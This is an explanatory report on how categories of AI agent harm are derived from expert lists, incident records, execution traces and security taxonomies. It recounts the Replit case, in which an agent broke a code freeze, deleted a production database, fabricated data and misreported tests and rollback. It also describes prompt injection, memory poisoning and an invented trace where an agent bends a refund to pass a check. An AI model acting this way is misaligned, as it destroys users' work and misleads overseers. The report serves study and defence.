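# How categories of harm by AI agents are derived from expert lists, incident records, execution traces and security taxonomies

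## What a category of agent harm is and where such categories come from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and acts on the results. Some agents write and run software, others manage a user's email, and a few can move money out of an account. People who test agents or record their failures sort the damage agents do into categories, such as "prompt injection", "data loss" or "unauthorized access". Testers need these categories to decide what to test for, and database keepers need them to decide which events are alike. The lists now in use differ in length, wording and the kind of thing a category names, largely because their makers started from different material.

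Lists of harm categories made for chatbots describe harmful text. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt for Qwen3Guard, a guard model, which is a language model that flags unsafe conversations. The prompt limits the verdict to the assistant's last reply and lists eight unsafe classes: violence, nonviolent illegal acts, sexual content, personal data, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. An agent can delete a folder or pay the wrong account and still give a reply that fits none of these classes. The evidence of the harm is then in the execution trace, the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

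Li and colleagues assembled 1,000 such traces, 497 of them unsafe, and gave them to a range of models. Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4% of the unsafe traces, and LlamaGuard3, a guard model from Meta, flagged 3.8%. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes a guard model that researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained on agent traces. It flagged 88.9%, although about four in ten of its alarms were false. That model has just 4 billion parameters, so size does not explain the low scores of the other two. Those two are chatbot guards and ran with their own prompts, so their scores mostly measure how badly a list written for text fits a record of actions.

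### The Replit incident of July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a company that runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app for that community on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs the software that a user describes in plain language. He posted about the work on X day by day, and the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of an article from the news site The Register, quotes many of those posts in order. SaaStr later published its own account.

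On July 17, the eighth day of the project according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported a test result. On July 18 he announced that the agent had deleted the production database behind the live app, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent ran database queries, got empty results and then executed destructive commands; Hackaday (2025) identifies a database push command. The commands reached live data because Replit at that time gave each app a single database for both development and customers, an arrangement SaaStr concedes it had never imagined.

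When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run unauthorized commands because it panicked over the empty queries, and it called the event "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune (2025). It also wrote that a rollback to an earlier version of the database would not work, but on July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. On July 20 he wrote that the agent had broken a freeze again, seconds after he had posted that no one could enforce one.

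The same day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still carry over to production when the user publishes the app.

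Retellings differ on points that affect how the event is classified. Hackaday wrote that no rollback existed and that everything was lost, which Lemkin's own posts contradict. Fortune describes the freeze as a protective measure on the system, but Lemkin and SaaStr both wrote that the platform could not enforce a freeze, so it was only an instruction in a chat. It is also unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr connects them with code changes, while The Register quotes the remark directly after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. The talk of panic deserves little weight because the agent produced it when Lemkin pressed for an explanation, and the same agent was wrong about the rollback. Outsiders have the posts, the screenshots and Masad's confirmation, but not Replit's logs.

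### Incidents, realized harm, mechanism and consequence

An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm, or in which somebody showed that it could. Each database has its own criteria. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counts an event only if an agent took an action through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. It includes demonstrations on shipped products and excludes events on research prototypes. The paper also rebuilds the Replit case as an experiment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Its entry *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (OECD, 2026) describes a deletion much like Replit's, in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude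 Code ran destructive infrastructure commands during a server migration and removed a company's live systems and the backups.

Realized harm is a consequence that a real person or organization suffered. A demonstrated attack is a harm that researchers showed to be possible on a real product, without a victim. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference by comparing the Replit deletion with a June 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. The registry records the Copilot case as demonstrated because nobody documented a harmed customer. The Replit case is realized, and it is also a no-attacker failure, because the agent's own action caused the damage and nobody was trying to cause any.

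A realized harm is not always permanent. Kumar and colleagues describe "real data loss" at SaaStr, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists a loss of production data, but Lemkin had the records back a day after he reported them gone. SaaStr's permanent losses were the interruption and the wasted work. A classifier who reads only about the deletion will describe the consequence differently from one who also reads about the recovery.

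Consequence here means what was lost or damaged and who suffered the loss. Mechanism means how the harm came about, for instance through a tampered tool or an action on the wrong target. The two vary independently. A database can be deleted because an attacker hid an instruction or because the agent misread an empty query, and a hidden instruction can also lead to a leak or a fraudulent payment.

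### One event, three labels

*AgentDoG* formalizes this distinction in a taxonomy, a set of defined categories with rules for assigning cases to them. The taxonomy has three separate axes. Two axes, risk source and failure mode, classify the mechanism, and the third, real-world harm, classifies the consequence.

| Axis | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source (8) | Where the risk entered | Malicious user instruction or jailbreak; direct prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; unreliable information or misinformation; tool description injection; malicious tool execution; corrupted tool feedback; inherent agent or model failure |
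| Failure mode (14) | How the agent went wrong | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action; flawed planning or reasoning; incorrect tool parameters; choice of a malicious tool; tool misuse in a specific context; failure to validate tool outputs; insecure interaction or execution; procedural deviation or inaction; inefficient or wasteful execution; harmful or offensive content; instructions for harmful or illegal activity; malicious executables; unauthorized information disclosure; inaccurate, misleading or unverified information |
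| Real-world harm (10) | What damage followed | Privacy and confidentiality; financial and economic; security and system integrity; physical and health; psychological and emotional; reputational and interpersonal; information ecosystem and society; public services and resources; fairness and allocation; function and opportunity |

Prompt injection, which appears twice under risk source, means planting instructions that redirect an agent. Direct injection hides them in the user's prompt, and indirect injection hides them in a web page or document that the agent reads.

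Under Li and colleagues' rules, annotators give each unsafe trace one label per axis, working in causal order. The risk source is the earliest factor that introduced the unsafe condition. In the Replit case, that was arguably the shared database, but none of the eight categories covers a platform design that gives an agent access to live data. The closest fit is "inherent agent or model failure", though an annotator who considers the empty query results misleading could justify "unreliable information" instead.

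The failure mode is the dominant unsafe behavior. "Unconfirmed or over-privileged action" fits well here because its definition includes modifying files without verification or backups. Breaking the freeze would also count as procedural deviation, and the false statement about the rollback as inaccurate information, but neither is recorded because the rule allows only one label.

The consequence probably fits best under "security and system integrity", because no category names destroyed data and the privacy category covers exposure and misuse. Someone who gives weight to the successful rollback might prefer "function and opportunity", which includes wasted resources.

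So the same deletion can correctly be classified as an internal failure, an over-privileged action or a harm to system integrity. A list organized by source would group the Replit deletion with a hallucinated answer, while a list organized by consequence would group it with an intruder's sabotage of a server. Readers therefore can't compare totals from two lists without knowing which axis each one follows, and many lists mix axes. *AgentDoG* criticizes earlier schemes for treating prompt injection and unauthorized access as the same kind of category, when prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access is a consequence.

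Keeping the axes apart is hard in practice. *AgentDoG* describes unauthorized access as a real-world consequence in its introduction and as a form of agent behavior in its taxonomy chapter. Disclosure of private information likewise appears both as a failure mode and in the definition of privacy harm. To test how well people could apply the definitions, Li and colleagues had three graduate students with a background in agent safety each label 50 unsafe traces. Their labels matched the benchmark's final ones in 84.7% of cases for risk source, 84.7% for real-world harm and only 67.3% for failure mode. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to failure modes with similar meanings.

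### Top-down and bottom-up derivation

There are two basic ways to derive a list like this. In top-down derivation, experts write the categories first and then sort cases into them. In bottom-up derivation, researchers read the cases first and form categories from them, usually adding and merging categories until new cases stop producing new ones.

Li and colleagues describe AgentDoG's scheme as top-down. They divided the causal chain of an agent failure into stages and wrote categories for each, because collecting known types of risk tends to produce categories that overlap. They then generated cases from the categories. For each trace, software picked a combination of risk source, failure mode and harm, a language model planned a matching scenario, and further model calls wrote the user's request, the tool results and the agent's replies. This method gives good control over variety, but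 the benchmark's 497 unsafe traces cannot cover all 1,120 combinations of the 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms.

Within months, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the scheme to two products in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, adding categories but keeping all three axes. For OpenClaw, an agent that works across a user's tools, sessions and message channels, they added failures such as approval bypass and messages sent through the wrong channel, and an eleventh kind of harm covering compliance, legal and auditability problems. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they added categories such as "destructive workspace mutation" but did not change the list of harms. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adopts these changes and explains that the fixed categories could no longer capture the risks of particular settings.

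The original list appeared about six months after Lemkin's posts about the Replit deletion, but it had no category that named what happened. "Destructive workspace mutation", added in the revision, comes closer. The revision was also top-down. Yang and colleagues looked at what each product can do, including its approvals, shells and stored sessions, and reasoned from that to what might go wrong.

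Lists of agent harms draw on four sources. The oldest is expert judgment, and its best-known products are the ranked lists from OWASP, a software security foundation. Another is execution traces, which researchers often label using techniques from grounded theory, a sociological method for building concepts out of data. Language models can also generate categories or scenarios when prompted. The fourth source is incident reports, which include news stories, victims' accounts, security advisories and company statements.

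Each of these sources would have given a different view of the Replit case. A trace would contain the exact command and the query results before it, but it could easily end before anyone knew the data was recoverable. The public reports cover the loss and the recovery, but for the mechanism they rely on screenshots and the agent's own unreliable explanations. An expert could have warned against a shared database without any incident, but couldn't have told how often the danger leads to damage. A language model might have produced the same warning if its training text contained something like it.

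When judging any list of harm categories, it helps to ask what material it was made from, who or what drew the boundaries between categories, and which harms could not have appeared in it, however carefully its makers worked.

AgentDoG's original scheme came from the researchers' analysis of how an agent runs and their criticism of earlier benchmarks. The researchers drew the boundaries between categories, and the rule of one label per axis made those boundaries stricter. A harm that nobody had thought to write down could not have appeared, because every unsafe trace began as a choice among existing categories. Human checking does little to change that. Five reviewers went through all 1,000 traces and corrected 165 labels on 129 of the unsafe ones, but they were choosing from the same list, and neither the risk sources nor the failure modes include an "other" category for cases that fit nowhere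 else.

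## Lists agreed by security experts

Expert lists collect risks that specialists can warn about in advance, as they could have done with Replit's shared database. Specialists identify these risks by examining the parts of a system and drawing on experience with attacks on older software. They settle the categories through drafting, comments and sometimes a vote. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes several such lists, including one of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its lists have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents.

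### OWASP's 17 agentic threats

OWASP's GenAI Security Project began publishing guidance on agents in February 2025 with a list of threats. The current version, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), dates from December 2025 and contains 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. Security teams have formal methods for finding threats, known as threat modeling, in which they study a system from an attacker's point of view. One method, MAESTRO, examines an agent layer by layer. The project recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO, but its own writers "do not follow a specific methodology". They explain that formal methods can put newcomers off and that MAESTRO also covers threats that are not specific to agents.

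They worked from a diagram of a typical agent instead. It shows an application that takes requests in ordinary language, one or more language models that do the reasoning, the tools and services they call, long-term memory and other sources of data. A second diagram adds more agents and the messages between them. They used these diagrams to identify threats, sketched attack scenarios for each threat and compared the results with OWASP's existing lists. They also drew on earlier work by the US standards agency NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and security vendors.

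Memory poisoning, the first threat on the list, shows how experts can identify a threat from the diagram without needing a recorded incident. OWASP's list for language model applications already covered the poisoning of training data. An agent with long-term memory is also vulnerable while in use, because an attacker can plant false information that the agent will consult in later sessions. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until it records chartered flights as free.

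Ten of the 17 threats concern a single agent: memory poisoning, tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, cascading hallucinations, manipulation of goals, misaligned and deceptive behavior, untraceable actions, identity spoofing and unexpected code execution. Two involve the people around the agent. An attacker may overwhelm them with approval requests or manipulate them through an agent they trust. Four arise in systems with several agents: poisoned messages, rogue agents, abuse of the trust between agents and flaws in the protocols that connect them. The last is a compromised supply chain, in which developers build a harmful model, library or tool into the agent.

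The categories overlap in places. For example, agent hijacking, in which planted data makes an agent carry out unintended actions, appears under both tool misuse and goal manipulation. The document also says it adds no supply chain threat because OWASP's other list has one, yet it lists "Supply Chain Compromise" as T17. The statement is probably left over from an earlier version. The project's leaders describe version 1.1 as a minor update to align the threats with a new Top 10, which has a supply chain entry.

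OWASP credits 39 contributors and seven reviewers. Several contributors work for companies that sell security products, including Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Trend Micro and Zenity. Others work for software companies, banks, Hilton and Lyft. The reviewers include researchers from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. None of the stated employers is a consumer group or trade union.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

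OWASP condensed this work into a ranked list of ten risks and released it in December 2025. On its resource page, OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario mention hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. The leaders issued a public draft, collected comments and submitted the text to a review board that included members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Cisco and Zenity.

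In their post, the leaders describe drafting and review but give no rule for proposing or merging entries. They also report no vote or score that would explain why goal hijacking comes first and rogue agents last, so readers can't tell whether the order reflects frequency, severity or the reviewers' sense of urgency.

Comparing the two lists suggests how some threats were merged. Privilege compromise and identity spoofing, which are separate threats in the longer list, both fit under "Identity and Privilege Abuse". Poisoned messages and flawed protocols both fit under "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". Resource overload and untraceable actions have no separate entries among the ten.

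The table lists the ten codes and the incidents that the launch post links to them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which appears in one entry, is a standard way to connect agents to tools.

| Code | Name | What it covers | Incident in the launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden or injected instructions redirect the agent's objectives | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent turns a legitimate tool to a harmful use | Amazon Q |
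| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked, shared or inherited credentials let an agent act beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tools or other components that the agent loads are malicious or poisoned | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language input leads the agent to run code that nobody authorized | AutoGPT remote code execution |
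| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted information changes the agent's behavior long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through connected systems and grows in effect | None |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
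| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts on its own against its purpose, sometimes concealing it | Replit |

Some entries contain several narrower risks. Under ASI03, for example, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber lists abuse of delegated privileges, escalation through memory, and agents sharing one identity.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that they designed the entries to respond to incidents and that the risks "are not theoretical". Their examples support this only in part. They name no incident in the post for four of the ten entries, and they also count events without a victim as incidents. EchoLeak, for example, was a June 2025 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Incidents evidently helped the leaders illustrate and justify their categories, but it is less clear that incidents produced them, since most of the ten have a close counterpart in the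 threat list.

OWASP's longer list is even less strict about evidence. Its scenarios for misaligned behavior include a military simulation in which a drone reportedly treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle and caused deaths. Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force colonel who had told that story in 2023, said within days that the Air Force had never run such a simulation and that he had been describing a thought experiment. The scenario can still illustrate a worry, but a reader of the 2025 document could easily mistake it for something that happened.

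### Microsoft's failure modes and an earlier academic list

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, began its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) by cataloguing failures it had found while attacking agents inside Microsoft. It then refined the draft with other parts of the company, including researchers, the security response center and teams that build agents. Finally, it interviewed outside agent developers and refined the categories again.

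The red team divided its failure modes into security and safety, and separated those new to agents from those already known in other AI systems. The security failure modes have much in common with OWASP's threats, including memory poisoning, excessive permissions, and impersonation of one agent by another. The safety failure modes include some that OWASP's agentic lists do not name, such as the amplification of bias, users' emotional attachment to an agent, and organizational knowledge loss, which occurs when a company delegates so much to agents that its staff no longer know how the work is done.

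The red team also tested one of its categories. It built an email assistant with a memory and sent it a message telling it to remember to forward certain later emails to the attacker. The attack worked about 40% of the time, and more than 80% of the time once the assistant had instructions to check its memory before answering. Unlike a scenario, the experiment shows that the failure happens and that an ordinary design choice makes it more likely, but it doesn't show how often attackers do this to real users.

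Agreement between the Microsoft and OWASP lists is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same small community wrote and checked both. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's threat list, and two leaders of Microsoft's red team, Peter Bryan and Dan Jones, sat on the review board for OWASP's Top 10.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, an older academic paper, shows what a list can look like when it comes from outside the security field. Alan Chan and colleagues published it in 2023 for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, before agents built on language models were in wide commercial use. The paper names four properties that make a system more agentic: people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it, its actions affect the world without a human in between, it behaves as if pursuing an objective, and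 it plans over long periods. It does not define an agent by its components.

They argued that these properties could lead to harms that build up slowly and spread widely, often at the expense of people who are already marginalized. They also described collective disempowerment, in which people hand over so many decisions to automated systems that they lose the ability to steer their institutions. Neither kind of harm needs an attacker or would produce a single event that a database could date. Both are hard to turn into a test, which may be one reason why lists for security teams leave them out. Their absence from OWASP's Top 10 therefore reflects the list's purpose and is little evidence that they are unlikely.

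### A vote checked against 7,714 incidents

OWASP's older AI list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers software built on large language models (LLMs), whether or not it acts as an agent. Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks mattered most, and until 2026 the vote alone decided the ranking. OWASP's list for web applications has long used more evidence. Its 2025 edition uses contributed data on more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out.

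The edition that OWASP (2026) published on August 3 was the first to compare the vote with a record of incidents. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort them and found that 6,639, or 86%, contained enough detail. In the final ranking, the vote counted for three-quarters and the incident record for one-quarter. The project's leaders said they favored the vote because the list is a consensus product and because one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgment of people who deal with these systems daily. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry noticeably where the vote and the incident record differed widely.

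| 2026 rank | Entry | What it covers | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches an unauthorized channel | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Too many functions, permissions or freedoms allow damaging actions | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Models, data or other components are compromised or not what they claim to be | 3 |
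| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data or fine-tuning corrupts a model or what it retrieves | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts money or computing capacity, or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a decision or an action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts instructions or other context that users should not see | 7 |
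| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attacks exploit the similarity search that selects documents for the model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Software passes the model's output on without checking it | 5 |

The expert vote and the incident record both moved excessive agency up the list, from sixth place to third. They also agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a web security company, calls disclosure the only entry on which the two sources fully agreed. But Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's press release (2026), says this of excessive agency.

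The vote and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten if ranked by the raw number of incidents. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record.

#### How the weighting moves a rank

Press and vendor accounts of the method give the weights without the formula, so a worked example needs an assumption. Suppose the project simply averaged ranks:

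final score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the record

Entries with lower scores rank higher. If misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and second in the record, its score would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. An entry ranked eighth in both would score 8, so misinformation would rank above it even though voters considered misinformation less serious. With equal weights, misinformation would score 5.5 and rank even higher.

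The same formula doesn't explain prompt injection's rank. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten in the record. Even if it was eleventh in the record, it would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would score 2 if both sources placed it second, and would then rank first. OWASP kept prompt injection first, so the project probably did something other than average ranks.

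The ranking may be based on combined scores, which preserve the size of a lead. Suppose prompt injection scored 100 points in the vote and 10 in the incident record, while disclosure scored 75 and 80. If the vote counted three times as much as the record, the totals would be 77.5 and 76.25, and prompt injection would stay narrowly ahead. In general, these weights let a lead in the vote outweigh any deficit in the record that is less than three times as large. The project leaders may instead have made an exception for prompt injection. Invicti writes that their explanation for its low incident count is the main reason it kept its place, whereas ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every rank.

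Changes in rank between editions are also a poor measure of what the incident data contributed. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, but the 2026 edition used a new vote as well as the incident data, and OWASP had widened the definitions of several entries. Isolating the effect of the data would require the results of the 2026 vote alone.

#### Why vote and record disagreed

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count for prompt injection: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if prompt injection rarely caused serious harm. Incident rates at organizations with weak defenses would help separate the two explanations. If OWASP's explanation is right, those organizations should suffer many more injections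 than well-defended ones.

The way incidents were classified is another possible explanation. Prompt injection is a mechanism and disclosure of sensitive information is a consequence, so one incident can involve both, as when an email with hidden instructions makes an assistant leak a customer file. If the classifiers gave each incident only one category and the incident report focused on the leak, the incident would have been counted as disclosure. The count for misinformation could be high for a similar reason, because a journalist or user can see a wrong answer without knowing what caused it. ReversingLabs does not give its rules for such cases or the classifiers' error rate.

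Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused real harm. This distinction is slightly too simple, because the 7,714 records combine reports of harm with entries from vulnerability databases, which list software flaws, many of which never hurt anyone. A category could therefore rank high mainly because researchers look for it.

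Prompt injection fell outside the top ten on incidents, so at least ten other categories must have ranked above it. The published list has only nine other entries, which means the project either left out at least one category with more recorded incidents than prompt injection or merged it into another entry.

### What experts can see early

The strongest argument for expert lists is that they can identify a risk before it causes harm. Excessive agency ranked eighth on OWASP's 2023 list, about two years before the Replit deletion. OWASP traces the risk to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. One of its examples is a connection that is meant only to read data but also has permission to change and delete it. Lemkin's case was similar, because an agent could send destructive commands to a production database. A team that had followed the OWASP entry would have separated its development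 and production databases without knowing about the SaaStr incident. The 2026 incident record later supported the warning.

Communication between agents (ASI07) may prove to be a similar case. OWASP's leaders named no incident for it, but a company that plans to connect dozens of agents has good reason to authenticate their messages before somebody forges one. An incident registry would contain no evidence of this risk until the first forgery had been discovered.

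However, a list based on experts' foresight has no built-in way to correct their mistakes. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, an attack on databases that careful programming largely prevents. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. The experts identified the right danger but overestimated how far developers could remove it. They also seem to have underestimated the danger of misinformation, if the incident record is a fair guide. An expert list is therefore more useful for deciding whether to add a test than for deciding how much of a budget to give it.

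### Objections and OWASP's replies

#### The contributors' trade

Many contributors defend against the threats on the list for a living. When OWASP (2025) announced the agentic Top 10, its press release included endorsements from security companies, and one of them, HUMAN, recommended its own product for governing agents. Two Zenity employees are core contributors to the threat list, the company supports the project, and its chief technology officer was on the Top 10's review board.

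OWASP replies that the project is vendor-neutral, gives sponsors no special role in its governance and releases everything under open licenses. The review board also includes people from public bodies, who have no product to sell. These safeguards make it harder for a company to buy an entry, but they do less to correct the bias of people who work on injection attacks every day and so think of those attacks first. This bias would produce a low vote for misinformation and a high one for prompt injection. The defense effect would produce the same result if practitioners were right about prompt injection, so the disagreement of 2026 doesn't show whether the vote was biased. A breakdown of the vote by occupation could help, for instance by showing whether bank staff and hotel operators ranked misinformation higher than security vendors did.

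#### A fixed length

A list of ten is easy to remember and put into a contract, but every new entry must replace or absorb an old one. OWASP added no categories for 2026. It put instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, counterfeit model files under supply chain, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that extra categories with little in them would have fragmented the list without making it more useful, and that these risks had already led to incidents while they had no category of their own.

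That is a fair defense of a document meant to raise awareness. But harms are harder to count when an entry can keep its name while its contents change. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in the same edition that broadened its definition, and Patel warns against concluding that the risk has declined. The codes also change meaning between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026, so a test report that cites the code without the year is ambiguous.

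#### An attacker in almost every entry

Of the 17 threats defined in OWASP's list, 15 require an attacker or a malicious or compromised component. The other two are misaligned behavior and untraceable actions. Most of the threats involve an adversary because threat modeling starts with one, and OWASP says it writes for people who defend systems.

The framing nevertheless affects the descriptions of failures that need no adversary. The first explanation of cascading hallucinations involves no attack. An agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents accept and act on the error. In the table of threats, the same phenomenon appears as "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", which "exploit" the model's tendency to invent things. The description of misaligned behavior changes in a similar way. According to the table, it arises without direct malicious input, and this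 fits an example about home security cameras, in which the agent approves suspicious access requests to spare users annoyance. In an example about an office assistant, however, an attacker uses a hidden prompt to make the assistant steal data while it shows the user a harmless summary.

A tester who follows the attack versions will build tests that involve an attacker and may never try an ordinary request on a badly configured system. OWASP can answer that other entries fill this gap, since excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave, and neither cascading failures nor rogue agents strictly requires an attacker. OWASP also advises readers to use its LLM and agentic lists together, because the LLM list treats the model as a component and the agentic list treats it as an actor.

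The Replit deletion tests that answer. It involved no attacker, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues assign it to ASI10, rogue agents, alongside misalignment and concealment. Tenable (2025), a security company, summarizes the same entry as covering compromised agents, although nobody had compromised Replit's agent. Under the LLM list, the deletion would fit excessive agency. That label draws attention to permissions, which Replit fixed by separating the development and production databases, whereas "rogue" draws attention to the agent's character, for which the main evidence is unreliable explanations in a chat.

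## Categories coded from agents' execution traces

Most researchers who derive categories bottom-up from execution traces follow grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967.

### Grounded theory on one invented trace

Suppose a customer has paid twice for order 4417 and a shop's support agent has to refund one payment. The table shows an invented trace of the agent's run, with the labels a researcher might write beside it.

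| Steps | What the trace records | Open code |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The agent searches for the customer's surname, gets orders 4471 and 4417, and opens the first | Takes first match |
| 3–4 | It requests an $80 refund, which the payment tool rejects because order 4471 cost $60, and then requests $60 | Adjusts request to pass check |
| 5 | It tells the customer that it has refunded order 4417 | Reports unchecked success |

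Writing these labels is called open coding. A good label names a kind of behavior. "Adjusts request to pass check" is better than "requests a refund twice", which only repeats the log, because it could also describe an agent that deletes a failing software test.

Axial coding groups labels from many traces and records how the groups are connected. If an agent in a second trace emails the first Anna in an address book, and an agent in a third trace edits the newest file without reading its name, the labels for these actions could join "takes first match" in the category "acts on an unverified target". The researcher would also connect the rejected amount in the refund trace to the agent's smaller request, because the rejection was a sign that the agent had the wrong order and the smaller request removed that sign.

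In constant comparison, the researcher checks every new trace against the categories so far. A trace in which an agent books a hotel in the wrong Portland fits the existing category. One in which an agent finds the right order but refunds $800 does not, so the researcher must widen the definition or add a category. The written definitions and decision rules make up the codebook. In the last stage, called selective or theoretical coding, the researcher arranges the categories around a central one, which here might be "treats a tool's acceptance as proof".

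Coding ends at saturation, when new cases stop producing new categories. Researchers decide how many cases in a row must add nothing new. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), an interview study of people who build agents, counted its theory as saturated because the last 11 interviews had added no new properties or relationships. Its researchers also used theoretical sampling, which means choosing the next cases to fill known gaps. They recruited people whose job or industry was likely to supply the missing information.

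Several people usually code the same material so that they can measure their agreement. In the sequence that *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (2021) recommends, they consider saturation only after agreement has passed a threshold. Most studies of agent traces use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

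Two coders who agree on 90% of cases when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.8. A high kappa shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the list is complete, because coders can agree perfectly even when an important category is missing.

### Coding by hand: MAST and AgentRx

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied the method to systems in which several agents share a task. Six experts worked on the project, and the close reading covered 150 traces. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, in coordination between agents, and in checking the result. The modes include step repetition and loss of conversation history. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure if it does not achieve the task's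 objectives, and they do not claim that their list covers every failure.

A failed trace often contains several of these modes, and a developer can't tell from a count of them which one caused the run to fail. In February 2026, Barke, Goyal and colleagues tried to identify that mode in *AGENTRX*. Three annotators coded 125 failed traces from three sources: 39 from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service; 42 from Flash, a system that follows troubleshooting guides for cloud outages; and 44 from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks.

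They read each trace twice. On the first pass, they marked every failure with its step number, an open code and a reason. On the second, they looked for the critical failure, which is the earliest one the agent did not recover from. Only this failure determined the trace's category. In the refund example, the critical failure would be opening order 4471, because everything afterwards followed from it.

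The annotators continued until saturation and ended with nine categories:

- failure to follow instructions or the plan
- invention of new information
- invalid tool call
- misinterpretation of tool output
- a plan that misunderstands the user's goal
- missing information from the user
- a request for which the agent has no tool
- a block by a safety policy or access restriction
- system failure, such as an unreachable service

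Barke and colleagues then froze the definitions and applied them to 45 traces from other collections, 35 of them from MAST's. They treat this as a check that the categories transfer. The check is useful but lenient, because the nine categories include no "other" class and annotators have to assign an odd case to the nearest fit. The published percentages account for only 44 of the 45 traces. The kappa of 0.89 comes from 30 traces in the three original sources, so it does not measure agreement on the new traces.

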